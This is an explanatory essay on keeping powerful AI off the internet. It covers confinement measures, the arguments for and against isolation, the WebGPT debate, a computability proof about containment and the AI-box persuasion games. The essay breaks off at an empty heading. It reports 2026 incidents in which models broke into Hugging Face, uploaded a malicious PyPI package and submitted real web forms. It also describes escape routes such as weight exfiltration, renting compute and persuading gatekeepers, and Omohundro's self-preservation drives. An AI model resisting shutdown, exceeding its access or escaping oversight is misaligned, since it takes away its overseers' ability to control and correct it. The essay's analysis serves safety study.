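# Keeping powerful AI off the internet: the argument, the security measures and the proposed oversight of research

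## What internet access gives an AI system, and what it means to confine one

Confinement, also called "containment" or "boxing", means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect outside the computer it runs on. The most debated measure is keeping the system off the internet. This idea was circulating by the early 1990s as a precaution against superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. It remained mostly a thought experiment for some thirty years but is now a practical engineering decision. According to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026), in October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, moved all training of its most advanced models from the live web to a stored copy, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut live internet access for its internal evaluations.

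### Where the network comes in

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Training adjusts these numbers in two main stages, and the internet has a quite different role in each.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. Microsoft AI (2026) reports pre-training its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news. Much of the text in such collections comes from the internet, but people and ordinary software gather it beforehand, so the model needs no connection while it learns. Disconnecting a finished model does not remove what it has already learned from many descriptions of how networks, companies and people work.

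Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Tasks such as repairing software or researching a question require the model to run code or look things up, so it may be connected to the internet while its weights are still changing. Some researchers had reasons unrelated to safety to train on stored pages instead, because live pages change between attempts and searching the web at that volume is expensive.

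An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. The model produces text, some of which is instructions, such as a search query or a command to run. An ordinary program around the model carries out each instruction and adds the result to the text that the model receives next, and this repeats until the task ends. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a November 2026 guide for people who run models on their own machines, explains that the weights "can't open a socket", meaning that they cannot start a network connection, and that only the tools can. Restricting an agent therefore means restricting its tools and the machine they run on. Developers usually put both in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model's code and actions run, and control its outbound traffic, the data sent from inside a protected network to the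 outside, which security engineers call "egress".

Before release, developers and outside bodies test the model. The most important tests for confinement are cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, often with its usual safeguards off. Anthropic describes running such tests without the classifiers and monitoring that it adds to public models, on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protects the company, but the test environment may still be able to reach the internet, and testers sometimes have a reason to allow it. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, turned on live internet access in an evaluation that began in July 2026 so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*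 (2026) attributes three incidents in other tests to accidental internet access, caused by a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

After testing, a company deploys a model internally, for its own staff, and externally, for customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards by stage and assigns sandboxes to the research stage. Tight confinement can matter more during development than after release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training (training to behave as the developer intends). After release, an agent's internet connection is often what the customer is paying for.

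### Degrees of access

Several arrangements lie between no internet connection and an unrestricted one, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which of them is acceptable for which model.

The strictest form of confinement is an air gap, which means the computer has no network connection to the outside world. People carry data in and out by hand. The model can still calculate, write and run programs, and answer whoever sits at the machine. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, surveyed ways to test an AI of human-level ability or more, and found air gaps costly for developers and harder to maintain than they sound. Staff trying to fix a technical problem may connect something that should stay unconnected, and computers give off radio signals that a program can influence. OpenAI has not air-gapped its own training. Constantin reports that full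 isolation is not yet possible there because tests still need some outside links to run and to be monitored.

The next option is to give the model stored copies of web pages. The model searches and reads as if it were online, but its requests go to the developer's server and never reach the original sites. It cannot log in anywhere, submit a form to anyone, or see pages that appeared after the copy was made. OpenAI also sells a version of this to customers. Its *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for organisations with strict data-handling rules, in which ChatGPT uses indexed and cached pages instead of live search.

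An AI agent can also be given access to a package server. Programmers usually build software using packages, which are ready-made pieces of code written by other people, and an agent doing programming work needs them too. With access to a package server, a model can build much more of what a human programmer could, while still being unable to read web pages. It matters a good deal whether the server is a private copy or the public service, because a public service may also accept uploads. PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, lets users upload packages that strangers then install. In one of the 2026 incidents that Anthropic investigated, the model Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI.

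An allowlist is a list of the only addresses or services that a system may contact. Typically, every request passes through an intermediary computer, called a proxy, which refuses anything not on the list. The model can then use, say, one scientific database and the company's own code store. How much freedom this gives the model depends on what each listed service lets it do. A site where visitors can post messages or start programs allows far more than a page of documentation does. A careless allowlist can therefore be looser than supervised browsing, so the order given here is only rough.

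With access to the open web, a model can fetch any public page, including today's news, technical manuals and forum discussions. Fetching a page also sends information out, so the common term "read-only" access is misleading. The computer must first send a request to the machine that holds the page, and the address in that request can include words the requester chose, as it does in an ordinary search query. The machine's owner can record those words, and the machine may do more in response than return a page. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had noticed the problem by 2002, and listed "input-only access" of this sort among the concessions that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Web pages also contain forms, and Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude submitted real ones during tests and internal use.

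With full access, a model also has an email address, logins and a means of payment, so it can write to people, publish, buy things, hire workers and rent computers. It can do most of what an office worker does from a desk, at any hour and in many copies. Rented computers are especially important because if a model's weights reached a machine outside the developer's control, the developer could no longer switch that copy off.

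### Where the idea of confinement came from

The term "confinement" comes from computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program might secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, such a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

Lampson observed that total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would be enough to confine it. Lampson also judged this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls and can carry information. The workable version lets a confined program call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. Even then, information can get out through storage that an outsider reads later, or through a message with a legitimate purpose, such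 as the bill for the service. It can also get out through what Lampson named a covert channel, something not designed for communication at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the system is. Lampson thought a trustworthy system was possible in principle but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An easier option, for a customer willing to accept some leakage, was to cap how much information the covert channels could carry.

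Later security writers widened the problem from leaks to actions. The chapter *Confinement Problem* in a standard computer security textbook starts from Lampson and defines the task as preventing processes from taking disallowed actions, mainly by using sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). This is close to what confinement means for AI, except that an AI program may look for a way out by itself. In Lampson's story, a dishonest human had planned the leak in advance and was waiting to collect the information.

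In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) called confining superhuman machines "intrinsically impractical". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was answering Eric Drexler, known for work on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine such machines with rules or physical barriers and safely examine their results. Vinge described a person locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times slower. Over some years of their own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. The prisoner could escape without a faulty lock if the masters wanted the advice enough to act on it. Vinge gave no example of such advice, however, and the speed difference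 is an assumption. Vinge also expected that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than unrestricted rivals, and that competition would then favour the rivals.

A natural response is to build an oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, Bloom and Multicore list oracles among the standard proposals, along with periodic memory resets and strict limits on input and output. They add that even showing people text carries some risk.

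In 2002 Yudkowsky turned that risk into a game, the "AI box" experiment. One person plays the confined AI and another plays a gatekeeper who has the power to release it. They type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. The AI player may not offer real-world bribes, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, not through a verbal trick. Yudkowsky played the AI in March and July of that year, staking $10 and then $20 on being released, and published only the outcomes. Bloom and Multicore count five such games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and the gatekeeper gave in in many but not all of them. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right, because the conversations are secret, Yudkowsky's opponents had volunteered, and a gatekeeper in a chat room loses very little by saying yes. The games do count against the claim that a person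 who has resolved to refuse will always be able to.

By 2016 the discussion had moved towards engineering. Babcock and colleagues argued that a container must do more than block the network. It should also keep the AI from altering the logs that researchers read, shut the system down when a check fails, stop separate experiments from communicating, and return the hardware to a clean state afterwards. An air gap does not protect the integrity of the test data or the hardware. They sorted measures by how much trouble they cause the developer, from "light" (about as much as using a software library) to "heavy". Limiting an AI's output to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy. It might well stop the AI from persuading people to release it, but it would also remove most of the reason for building it.

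That trade-off is why people disagree about how much access a powerful model should have. Some would give it none, at least until its developers understand it far better. Others doubt that any isolation would contain a superintelligence. Some favour limited access behind several layers of security, and some think the benefits of a connected system justify the risk.

The other dispute is over who should decide. So far, developers have mostly done so. After its models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the research runs that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet, and restored the work only after reviewing it case by case. OpenAI says this involved great cost and delay. Its October rule against live access will stay until OpenAI judges that better safeguards are in place. Those who object to this arrangement want that judgment made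 by an oversight authority, a body outside the developer with power to inspect, license, restrict or stop AI research.

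## The case for keeping a powerful AI off the internet

The case for isolation does not assume that anyone will build a malicious machine. As a list of premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. An AI with almost any goal will achieve more of that goal if it has more resources, and less if someone stops it.
2. The internet offers room for copies of the AI, computing power, money, people to persuade and information about its overseers.
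3. If an AI escapes through such a connection, people may be unable to undo the escape.
4. Nobody can yet verify what goals a powerful AI has.
5. Internet access should therefore wait until somebody can.

The premises come from different people, and some of those people had doubts about the conclusion.

### Why a harmless goal might not be enough

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument for the first premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include tendencies to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources.

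The standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 conference talk published in 2009, the robot resists anyone who tries to turn it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also tries to break into other machines and copy itself.

The reasoning uses expected utility, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games next year if it stays on and none if someone unplugs it now. A 10% chance of being unplugged lowers its expected total to 900. Removing that chance would add 100 expected wins, and the robot's goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting someone to do so.

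Omohundro expects a real AI to reason this way because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and so would come to resemble the perfectly rational agent of economics.

This argument is about an idealised agent, and Omohundro offered no experiments. Language models get their behaviour from training, and it is unclear how closely they resemble an agent that has redesigned itself to be consistent. The words "unless explicitly counteracted" also leave a large exception. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) ends by recommending cooperative goals for AI systems and a legal structure to restrain them, and does not recommend isolation.

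Some critics reject the idea of "basic AI drives" altogether. One example is Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University. On this view, a chess program has no goals of its own, only the procedure that its programmers gave it. The physicist Max Tegmark offers a reply in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), where he asks whether someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would be reassured to hear that AI can't have goals. His point that machines can have goals seems right, but no missile has ever tried to avoid being switched off. To do that, a system must also represent itself as something people can switch off, and have a task that staying on would help with.

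The first premise is too strong, because an agent with one software bug to fix gains little from a second data centre. Tegmark's own version covers "almost any open-ended goal", which is more defensible. Changing the premise to cover "many goals, especially open-ended ones" would be safer. The argument can still hold with this wording if developers cannot tell which kind of goal they have produced, which is the fourth premise.

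### Which premise carries the weight

The second premise is hard to dispute as a list of what is online. Omohundro argues that the chess robot would seek computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and that its innocent goal would motivate "breaking into computers and robbing banks". But not every connection provides all these advantages. A model that searches stored web pages gets only information. To copy itself elsewhere, a model would have to reach the very large file that holds its weights and send it out. It can also try to persuade people without a network, as long as its developers read what it writes.

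If the drives exist, a powerful AI's spread across the internet would be irreversible. Omohundro expected a self-protecting system to keep copies of itself in different places, so that losing one would matter less, and to defend itself against intrusion. People would then have to find every copy, because any they missed could start spreading again. This is not very plausible for a weak model, which would need hardware that somebody owns and pays for and would probably make mistakes that gave it away.

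The fourth premise has better support than the other three. An opinion article in Scientific American cites a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that people cannot understand how AI systems work or predict what they will do, even when those systems are well short of superintelligence. The article concludes that the control problem has no solution. That conclusion is too strong for this argument, because if verification is impossible, the fifth line becomes a permanent ban.

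A more limited argument also supports the premise. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, pointed out in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that teaching an AI to be safe through reinforcement learning is much easier than writing out a goal that would make it safe. However, it is much harder to be sure what reinforcement learning has produced. Developers train today's models this way, so the models' goals are difficult to check. Watching their behaviour helps only partly, because a model that can work out when it is being tested may behave differently during tests.

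The argument depends most on its third premise, that people could not reliably reverse an escape. If they could, they could connect an AI with unverified goals, watch it and correct whatever went wrong, much as they do with other new software, and unverified goals alone would not justify waiting. This premise also depends more than the others on how capable the system is. It is false for an early chatbot and plausible for a superintelligence, but nobody has shown how capable a system must be for it to become true.

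The list also relies on the unstated assumption that cutting the connection prevents the escape. Omohundro's talk gives a reason to doubt this. Omohundro said that an intelligent system would treat barriers meant to stop it from modifying itself "as problems to solve", and the same reasoning applies to a barrier around the network. A more convincing first premise therefore gives a developer less reason to rely on the isolation it is supposed to justify.

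### Isolation among other controls, and the oracle

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, treated isolation as one of several ways to control an AI. A table in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) lists Bostrom's methods in two groups. Capability control limits what an AI can do. It includes boxing (isolating the AI), rewards that only humans can give, "stunting" (running the AI on inferior hardware or data) and tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection shapes what the AI is trying to do, for example by programming ethical principles into it or teaching it to behave within certain limits.

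Keeping an AI offline is one form of boxing. Another is physical containment, which the philosopher John Danaher describes in a summary of the book for IEET, a technology ethics think tank. It means removing devices such as robotic arms, and it might also require a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals the AI could send with its own processors.

In a press report that reappeared on Hot Air as *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom said that limiting an AI's abilities could be useful in the initial stages of developing a superintelligence, but that people could not expect to keep a superintelligence locked up "forever, or even for a short time". These remarks are consistent if the initial stages come before the system is superintelligent.

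An offline AI still has to be useful, or nobody would build it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and finds considerable difficulties even with this. In a shorter paper, Armstrong argues more bluntly that confining a superintelligence would not be enough to make it safe. It might persuade someone to release it, hide something harmful in a technology it designed for its owners, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off.

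Armstrong gives several reasons for keeping an AI in a box. If the physical box is good, the AI can escape only through persuasion or trickery, whereas an AI with access to a factory would have countless other ways out. A safe oracle should also be easier to specify than a safe AI that acts by itself. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an independent AI to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Finally, developers can add further checks once the box exists.

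The point about values is a good one, but it shifts part of the problem to the people who control and use the oracle. Libertarians and communists would ask it different questions, and Armstrong accepts that owners could use one selfishly or destructively. Even an oracle that passed every safety check would give a great deal of power to whoever was allowed to question it.

### Tegmark's list

By 2023 Tegmark was describing isolation as advice that the industry had already ignored. The essay, published in *Time* on 25 April 2023, compares superintelligence to an approaching asteroid and goes through the excuses that people give for not deflecting it. Under the excuse that "we've already taken all necessary precautions", Tegmark summarises what the conventional wisdom on avoiding an intelligence explosion used to be. (An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI designs better AI, which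 designs better AI in turn, until human ability is far behind.) The list has four items:

- Don't teach it to code, because coding makes it easier for an AI to improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum that it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API, a connection through which outside programmers can build the model into their own software, because some of them will have bad intentions.
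- Don't start an arms race, which rewards speed over safety.

Tegmark wrote that companies had broken all four rules, and he blamed competition more than bad faith. The rules include no test for when an AI is powerful enough for them to apply.

Tegmark's reason for the internet rule is also narrower than the argument above. In that line he is concerned with what the AI might learn, while the argument's premises are mostly about what it might do.

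### The dispute over WebGPT

One of the earliest breaches of the internet rule caused an argument well before Tegmark wrote. In 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then wrote an answer with citations. OpenAI first trained it to copy human demonstrations, then to produce answers that people preferred. People preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

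OpenAI acknowledged that giving its WebGPT model access to the web introduced new risks during training. The model could only send queries to Microsoft's Bing search service and follow existing links, but OpenAI said that even this "can have side-effects". Based on its experience with GPT-3, it judged the model to be nowhere near capable enough to exploit these side-effects dangerously. It said the risk would increase with capability and that it was working on safeguards.

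Critics on AI safety forums mostly accepted that GPT-3 was too weak to be dangerous, but they worried about where the work might lead. They argued that training a model by reinforcement on the live web rewards it for acting independently where its actions have permanent effects and people can hardly supervise them. They expected other developers to follow if the project succeeded. Some also thought that a leading company had a duty to set an example, and that keeping an AI offline was about the most basic precaution.

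Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT work, responded to this concern in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). Hilton took it seriously but thought the case for keeping models offline was weak. Hilton argued that models need less access to cause harm as they improve, so only very heavy restrictions would make them meaningfully safer, and the damage to research would be hard to justify. Trying web access early would also reveal problems "while the stakes are still low" and give institutions practice in handling them.

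The critics were baffled by the argument that a capable model's ability to do harm with very little access is a reason not to restrict access. To them, it sounded like a reason to restrict access more. They also thought high cost was a poor reason to skip a precaution that might prevent a catastrophe.

Other defenders gave a better version of this reply. They argued that a developer can get the same amount of useful work from a smarter model kept in isolation or a less smart one with more freedom. They preferred the second because they thought most of the danger came from making models smarter. A developer that trusted its isolation measures might build a far more dangerous model behind them, and a single leak would then be a disaster. They added that an AI working inside a company would have better ways to cause trouble than a web browser, such as its part in building the next model. Critics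 replied that a model can be more intelligent in some areas than in others. A developer might want a system that is brilliant at its task but ignorant of much else about the world, and isolation could help keep it that way.

WebGPT's defenders were probably right about the model itself, since hardly anyone claimed that it could do much damage. The critics seem to have been more right about where it was heading. Agents that use the web became ordinary products, and in October 2026 OpenAI moved the training of its most advanced models off the live web, which is close to what the critics had wanted almost five years earlier. But OpenAI did so after incidents had exposed the problem, which is roughly how Hilton expected institutions to learn, though the stakes may no longer have been low by then.

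### Isolation as a way to buy time

Hilton's post also gives an argument for isolation that does not depend on containing a superintelligence. There may be a period when AI systems can do serious damage but are still too weak to break out of a sandbox, and careless habits formed earlier could make that period more dangerous. Hilton did not find this persuasive and asked whether anyone had a better version.

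A better, more modest case for isolation is that it gives developers time to study a new system before connecting it. They would expect the isolation to fail eventually but hope to learn enough first. They could then fix the system, decide not to connect it, or stop building more powerful ones. This fits Bostrom's remark about initial stages.

The case for keeping a powerful AI off the internet holds up against objections that defeat the stronger claim that isolation can make a superintelligence safe. An AI might persuade its gatekeeper or find a channel that nobody had thought of, so nobody can promise that the box will hold. But anyone who only wants six months of study can accept that both will eventually happen, as long as they usually happen later than they would with an open connection. One participant in the forum discussions compared this to playing a chess engine that starts without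 its queen. The engine still wins every time, but it usually loses if it gives up its rooks as well, so a handicap can change the result without making the two sides equal.

Armstrong describes some of what researchers could do with the time. They could reset the system after each run, which prevents certain kinds of long-term plan. They could also ask it only questions that people could solve given enough time, then check a thousand of its answers, chosen at random after it has replied. If all thousand were correct, standard statistics would put its rate of false answers below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That would be good evidence that the system is ordinarily reliable, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't lie once, when the answer mattered most. It also wouldn't show whether the system's answers are reliable on questions that nobody can check.

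Researchers could also leave something valuable where the system is forbidden to go and see whether it goes there. Armstrong considers this test important early in development but almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise such an obvious trap. Time spent studying a system offline is therefore most useful while the system is still weak enough for the tests to work, and developers who connect a model before studying it lose the months when it is easiest to study.

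The modest case applies only if there is a period in which connecting a model to the internet would be dangerous and isolating it would mostly work. By 2026, models in tests had broken into outside systems, so developers can no longer put off the question of whether that period has begun. The case also depends on developers studying the model while it is isolated. If a company instead treats isolation as permission to train a stronger model, the WebGPT defenders' warning applies, and the delay may do more harm than good. The modest case therefore works best with a rule, set in advance, about what the developer must learn before it connects the model or builds the next one.

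### What a model already knows

Another objection to both versions is that a language model has already learned from pre-training how computer networks and confidence tricks work, and even how people propose to control AI, so keeping it off the internet may protect little.

The objection succeeds against one reason for isolation, the one on Tegmark's list, which is to stop an AI from learning how to manipulate people or gain power. Developers gave up that protection when they trained on web text, and limiting what the model reads afterwards would restore only part of it. Armstrong ranked restrictions on an oracle's input among the less useful precautions, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from the questions people asked it, and people would not know how much they had revealed. One exception is a test in which researchers put the same question to several oracles that cannot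 communicate. The oracles can deceive people only by all telling the same lie, which is harder if they know little about one another.

But the second premise lists other things besides knowledge. A model may know how cloud computing works and still have no computer to rent, no money to pay for it and no way to send its weights there. Its training data also stops at some date. The data may cover how companies generally oversee their models, but it cannot include who is on duty tonight, which passwords still work or what the model's overseers decided last week. A live connection could supply some of this information and would let the model act on what it already knows.

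## The case that isolation cannot hold a superintelligence

The modest case for isolation requires only that it contain an AI for a while. Some people think it could not contain a superintelligence even that long. They worry less about flaws in the security measures than about what happens once someone uses the system.

### Useful output as a way out

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers recommended creating the first powerful AI systems inside simulated worlds. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, lists his four rules: build the AI in a simulation, leave no exits ("red pills", after the film *The Matrix*), allow no outside input, and go slowly. He considered this both the safest and the most plausible route to superintelligence.

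Chalmers later concluded that a truly leakproof system would be impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to watch a simulation to get anything from it, and what they see affects them. An AI that knew enough about human psychology could behave in a way that made the watchers let it out, without ever talking to them. Its builders would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, by giving it no human writing and removing any hint that somebody had designed its world. Even then, Chalmers thought, a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He still favoured simulated worlds for the early stages, when people could probably watch a weaker system for some time without giving it any control.

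Today's language models, which learn from human writing, break the rule against outside input from the start.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point without the simulation in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that isolating an AI is easy if that is all anyone wants. Developers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never go near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless", because people want a superintelligence so that they can get things they could not invent themselves.

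Suppose the developers let the AI talk to only one person, Alice, who builds what it designs. Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't understand, since otherwise people would hardly have needed the AI. The AI can then act in the physical world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people often mistake this for a claim about manipulation. They do think a smart enough AI could manipulate Alice, but the argument works even if she can't be manipulated.

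That makes it a better argument than the one about persuasion, because it holds even if the gatekeeper is stricter. But its last step is too quick. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people lose the safety once they let the AI affect the world, but how much they lose depends on how well Alice can check what she receives, and checking is sometimes far easier than inventing. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. A new drug is much harder to check, because a trial can show that it works without showing what else it will do in twenty years. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) complained that a very well isolated AI might be good only for abstract mathematics, which also concedes that at least one kind of useful output is fairly safe. But a company probably wouldn't pay for a superintelligence and then ask it only for proofs.

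In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) observed that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, but he could find no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control highly capable machines. He concentrated on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and considered limits on its capabilities temporary measures at best. He concluded that people can hope for "safer AI" but never for completely safe AI, and that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is possible.

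The modest case for isolation is consistent with everything here except the last claim, which seems wrong. A precaution that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 5% would be very valuable, even though most people would still find 5% unacceptable.

### The proof from computability theory

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues tried to settle the question with a theorem. They started from the halting problem, the problem of finding a general method to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no such method can exist. Roughly, this is because someone could write a program that runs the method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

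The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm-checker, called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates, on a machine cut off from the world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: run T on I, and then carry out some definite harmful act that takes a finite time.
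4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful act only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer "yes" means that T stops, and "no" means that it never does.
6. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every program and every input. Nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

In symbols:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE ⟺ HaltHarm(T, I) harms people ⟺ T(I) halts

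For example, T could search the whole numbers for an exception to an unproved conjecture and stop if it finds one. To determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous, the checker would have to work out whether the conjecture is true.

Alfonseca and colleagues called a superintelligence "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They assumed that the machine can run any program that a general-purpose computer can, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and that it can do at least one harmful thing. A perfect controller would need a perfect harm-checker, which cannot exist, so the controller cannot exist either.

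Alfonseca and his colleagues allowed for imperfect checkers, since people handle other undecidable problems by accepting some mistakes. At best, the error rate could be as small as anyone liked, but never zero. In a news report on the paper, Alfonseca said that the theorem would remain "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever built an AI as generally capable as a human (Yuan, 2021). According to the same report, experts thought this might take another century or more, which already looks much too long.

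### What the proof leaves open

The paper's title overstates its theorem. Just before the proof, Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that people can already contain a superintelligence perfectly and are testing it to decide whether to let it out. The theorem is about that decision and gives no reason to expect containment to fail. It supports the premise that nobody can verify what a powerful AI would do, which is, if anything, a reason to keep the AI contained. The paper quotes Yampolskiy, who had already concluded in 2012 that an AI should never leave the box "regardless of circumstances".

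The theorem also concerns a checker that must work for every possible program, while a developer only needs to check one. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this objection within weeks of the theorem's publication, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response compares the result to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, though people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is harmless. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can completely verify simple systems, such as a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses.

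Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the "busy beaver", the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all the programs of a given small size that do stop. No general method can identify busy beavers, and when the paper came out nobody had settled the case of programs with five internal states, because researchers had not managed to analyze about 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem is undecidable.

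CSER also suggested that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It pointed out that a person with pencil and paper can work through any program too, but nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that formal verification, mathematically proving that software behaves as intended, works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine restricted in that way could not help with epidemics or climate change.

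CSER makes the stronger argument about the mathematics, but its practical advice does not fit today's models very well. It recommends writing code in a form that people can check, but nobody writes a language model's weights by hand. CSER itself warned that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

The theorem also relies on a strict definition of "containable", which requires the controller to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. Few guards work to that standard. The theorem does not exclude a guard that blocks everything it cannot verify. Such a guard is safe as long as it never passes something harmful, even if it turns away many harmless things. The simplest version passes nothing, like the dozen metres of concrete, while a less crude one might pass only proofs that a computer has checked. A guard can also set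 time limits, since running a calculation for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit.

Safe confinement may be mathematically possible, but no filter can be perfect without making the AI less useful. A cautious filter will keep blocking things that its owners want and that are probably harmless, and the owners can change its rules whenever they lose patience.

### The AI-box games

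That makes the people in charge the weak point, as Yudkowsky meant the AI-box games of 2002 to demonstrate. He was arguing with people who could not imagine anything that would make them release an AI. His *Shut up and do the impossible!* answers that this shows only that they have not yet found such an argument themselves.

He wrote down the full rules after the first two games. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the whole session, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. Many of the other rules favour the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and the game treats the cure as real. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on it. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can skip the week. The gatekeeper may not consult friends or a committee.

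These rules suit a test of whether talk alone can persuade one determined person, but they rule out what a sensible institution would rely on, which is waiting and asking somebody else. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who apparently found it uninteresting. In the discussion of that account, a reader said they would think a real AI's proposal over for a night and show it to other people.

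The game also handicaps the AI player, who is an ordinary human with only an evening to play. A real system might have years, and might find a way to escape without anyone's consent, so any win by the AI player is some evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both released him. People then offered thousands of dollars for a game, and he played three more after making sure that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these and lost the other two, which left him with three wins in five games, and he stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he began to lose. The footnote about the games on the book's website mentions a win but neither of the losses. It also describes a $20 bet that the gatekeeper paid, whereas under the terms on Yudkowsky's original page, the AI player pays if he fails to get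 out.

The later gatekeepers may have been firmer because the stakes were higher or because they were a different kind of opponent, and five games are too few to separate the two explanations. Yudkowsky's stated policy in 2002 was to play only people who seriously proposed boxing as a safety measure and could not imagine being persuaded. The later opponents seemed to him merely curious.

Justin Corwin's 26 games differed in other ways. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, Corwin approached the gatekeepers himself instead of waiting for volunteers, and set no time limit. Tuxedage has since reported two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a defeat. Since people are more likely to write up a surprising game than a dull one, nobody can work out a success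 rate from such accounts.

The secrecy rule is the biggest obstacle to learning more. Yudkowsky adopted it so that readers could not look at the conversation and say they would have held out, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether the winning arguments depended on the experiment being a game.

### Persuasion by real models

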